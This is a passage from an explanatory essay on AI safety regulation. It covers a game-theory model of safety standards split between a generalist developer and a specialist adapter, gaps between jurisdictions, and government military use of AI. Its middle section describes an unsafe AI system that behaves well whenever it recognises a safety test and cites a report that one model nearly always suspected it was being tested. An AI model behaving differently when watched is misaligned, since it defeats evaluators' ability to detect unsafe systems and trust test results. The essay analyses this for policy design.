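3. The generalist now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.4 even if it starts from nothing, so it stops investing in safety. This saves the generalist 0.0625 and reduces its revenue by only 0.05.
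4. The specialist does all the safety work itself and stops at 0.4, because going further would cost more than it would earn.

The rule lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4. Without it, the generalist would have had no reason to cut back, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the generalist would have lost 0.125 in revenue.

In this example, a standard for the specialist alone lowers safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.5, the standard exceeds the original level of safety, so the product becomes safer unless one of the companies gives up.

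Regulating the generalist as well can prevent the problem. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.25, no standard for the specialist lowers safety. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn about 17% more. Both gain because each wants the other to invest more, and the rule stops either from leaving the work to the other.

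Laufer and colleagues prove that in a wide range of similar games, at least one possible standard lowers safety. The proof assumes that both companies would invest in safety without regulation, and that improving safety doesn't make performance much more expensive. If customers pay nothing for safety, the effect disappears because the companies have no safety work to cut. This makes the result less relevant to catastrophic risks. For example, a hospital will pay for an AI system that gives its patients reliable advice, but probably not for safeguards that stop strangers from building weapons.

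The formal analysis also covers only one generalist and one specialist, so it leaves out competition. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

The company that develops an AI model and the business that adapts it may be in different jurisdictions. If the EU regulated only European businesses that adapt AI, an American developer could leave the safety work to them, making the model itself less safe. The EU has postponed many of its duties for particular uses of AI but kept those for general-purpose models, which avoids this problem. California, New York and Illinois also regulate the developers of advanced models directly.

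A light-touch rule can still be worth having if it applies to the right companies. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) would prefer an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. But he thinks light-touch rules may be easier to pass in the meantime, and discusses several ways they could reduce the risk of extinction.

### Telling safe systems from unsafe ones

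A rule changes a developer's choice only if it costs unsafe projects more than safe ones. Suppose an unsafe $1 billion project gains $100 million over a safe one, and the government penalises any system that fails a safety test. If 90% of unsafe systems fail and 10% of safe ones are failed by mistake, an unsafe system is 80 percentage points more likely to be penalised. The penalty must then exceed $125 million to make the safe project the better choice.

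An unsafe system might behave well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests and fails those no more often than a safe system would, its overall failure rate drops from 90% to 26%. That is only 16 points above the safe system's rate, so the penalty has to be more than $625 million. If the system always recognises the test, no penalty works, because safe and unsafe systems fail equally often.

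The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that one leading model nearly always considered that it might be being tested. Such suspicion makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model would behave worse outside tests.

Inspectors can rely less on tests by examining what a model does in ordinary use, or by checking whether a company's safeguards would contain a model that misbehaved. The auditors under the White House accord are supposed to assess these safeguards. Their findings will be useful only if they get enough access and time, and the accord leaves both uncertain.

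### When the government is the developer or main customer

The government would enforce the rules, but it may also want the most capable system for itself. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the administration's confidential review process would give the government priority access to advanced models. Companies have also become more willing to do military work. Abiri notes that Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons.

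Christiano's argument mostly doesn't apply when a government develops AI itself. A government project won't move abroad to escape a rule, but the government can exempt it, as the EU AI Act does for systems used only for military purposes. A fine would only move public money between departments. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may not care whether the unsafe system is 10% or 50% more efficient.

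A government that buys AI from companies can make safeguards a condition of its contracts without passing a law, and the condition applies wherever the supplier trains its models. But it can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models.

Armed forces have reasons to want controllable AI, since commanders need weapons that follow orders. But outsiders, especially rival governments, can't easily check a secret project. If the United States and China limited only commercial AI, each might suspect the other of continuing the same work in a military laboratory. The understanding they reached in Shenzhen wouldn't remove that suspicion, because it covers who makes military decisions, not how either country develops its systems.
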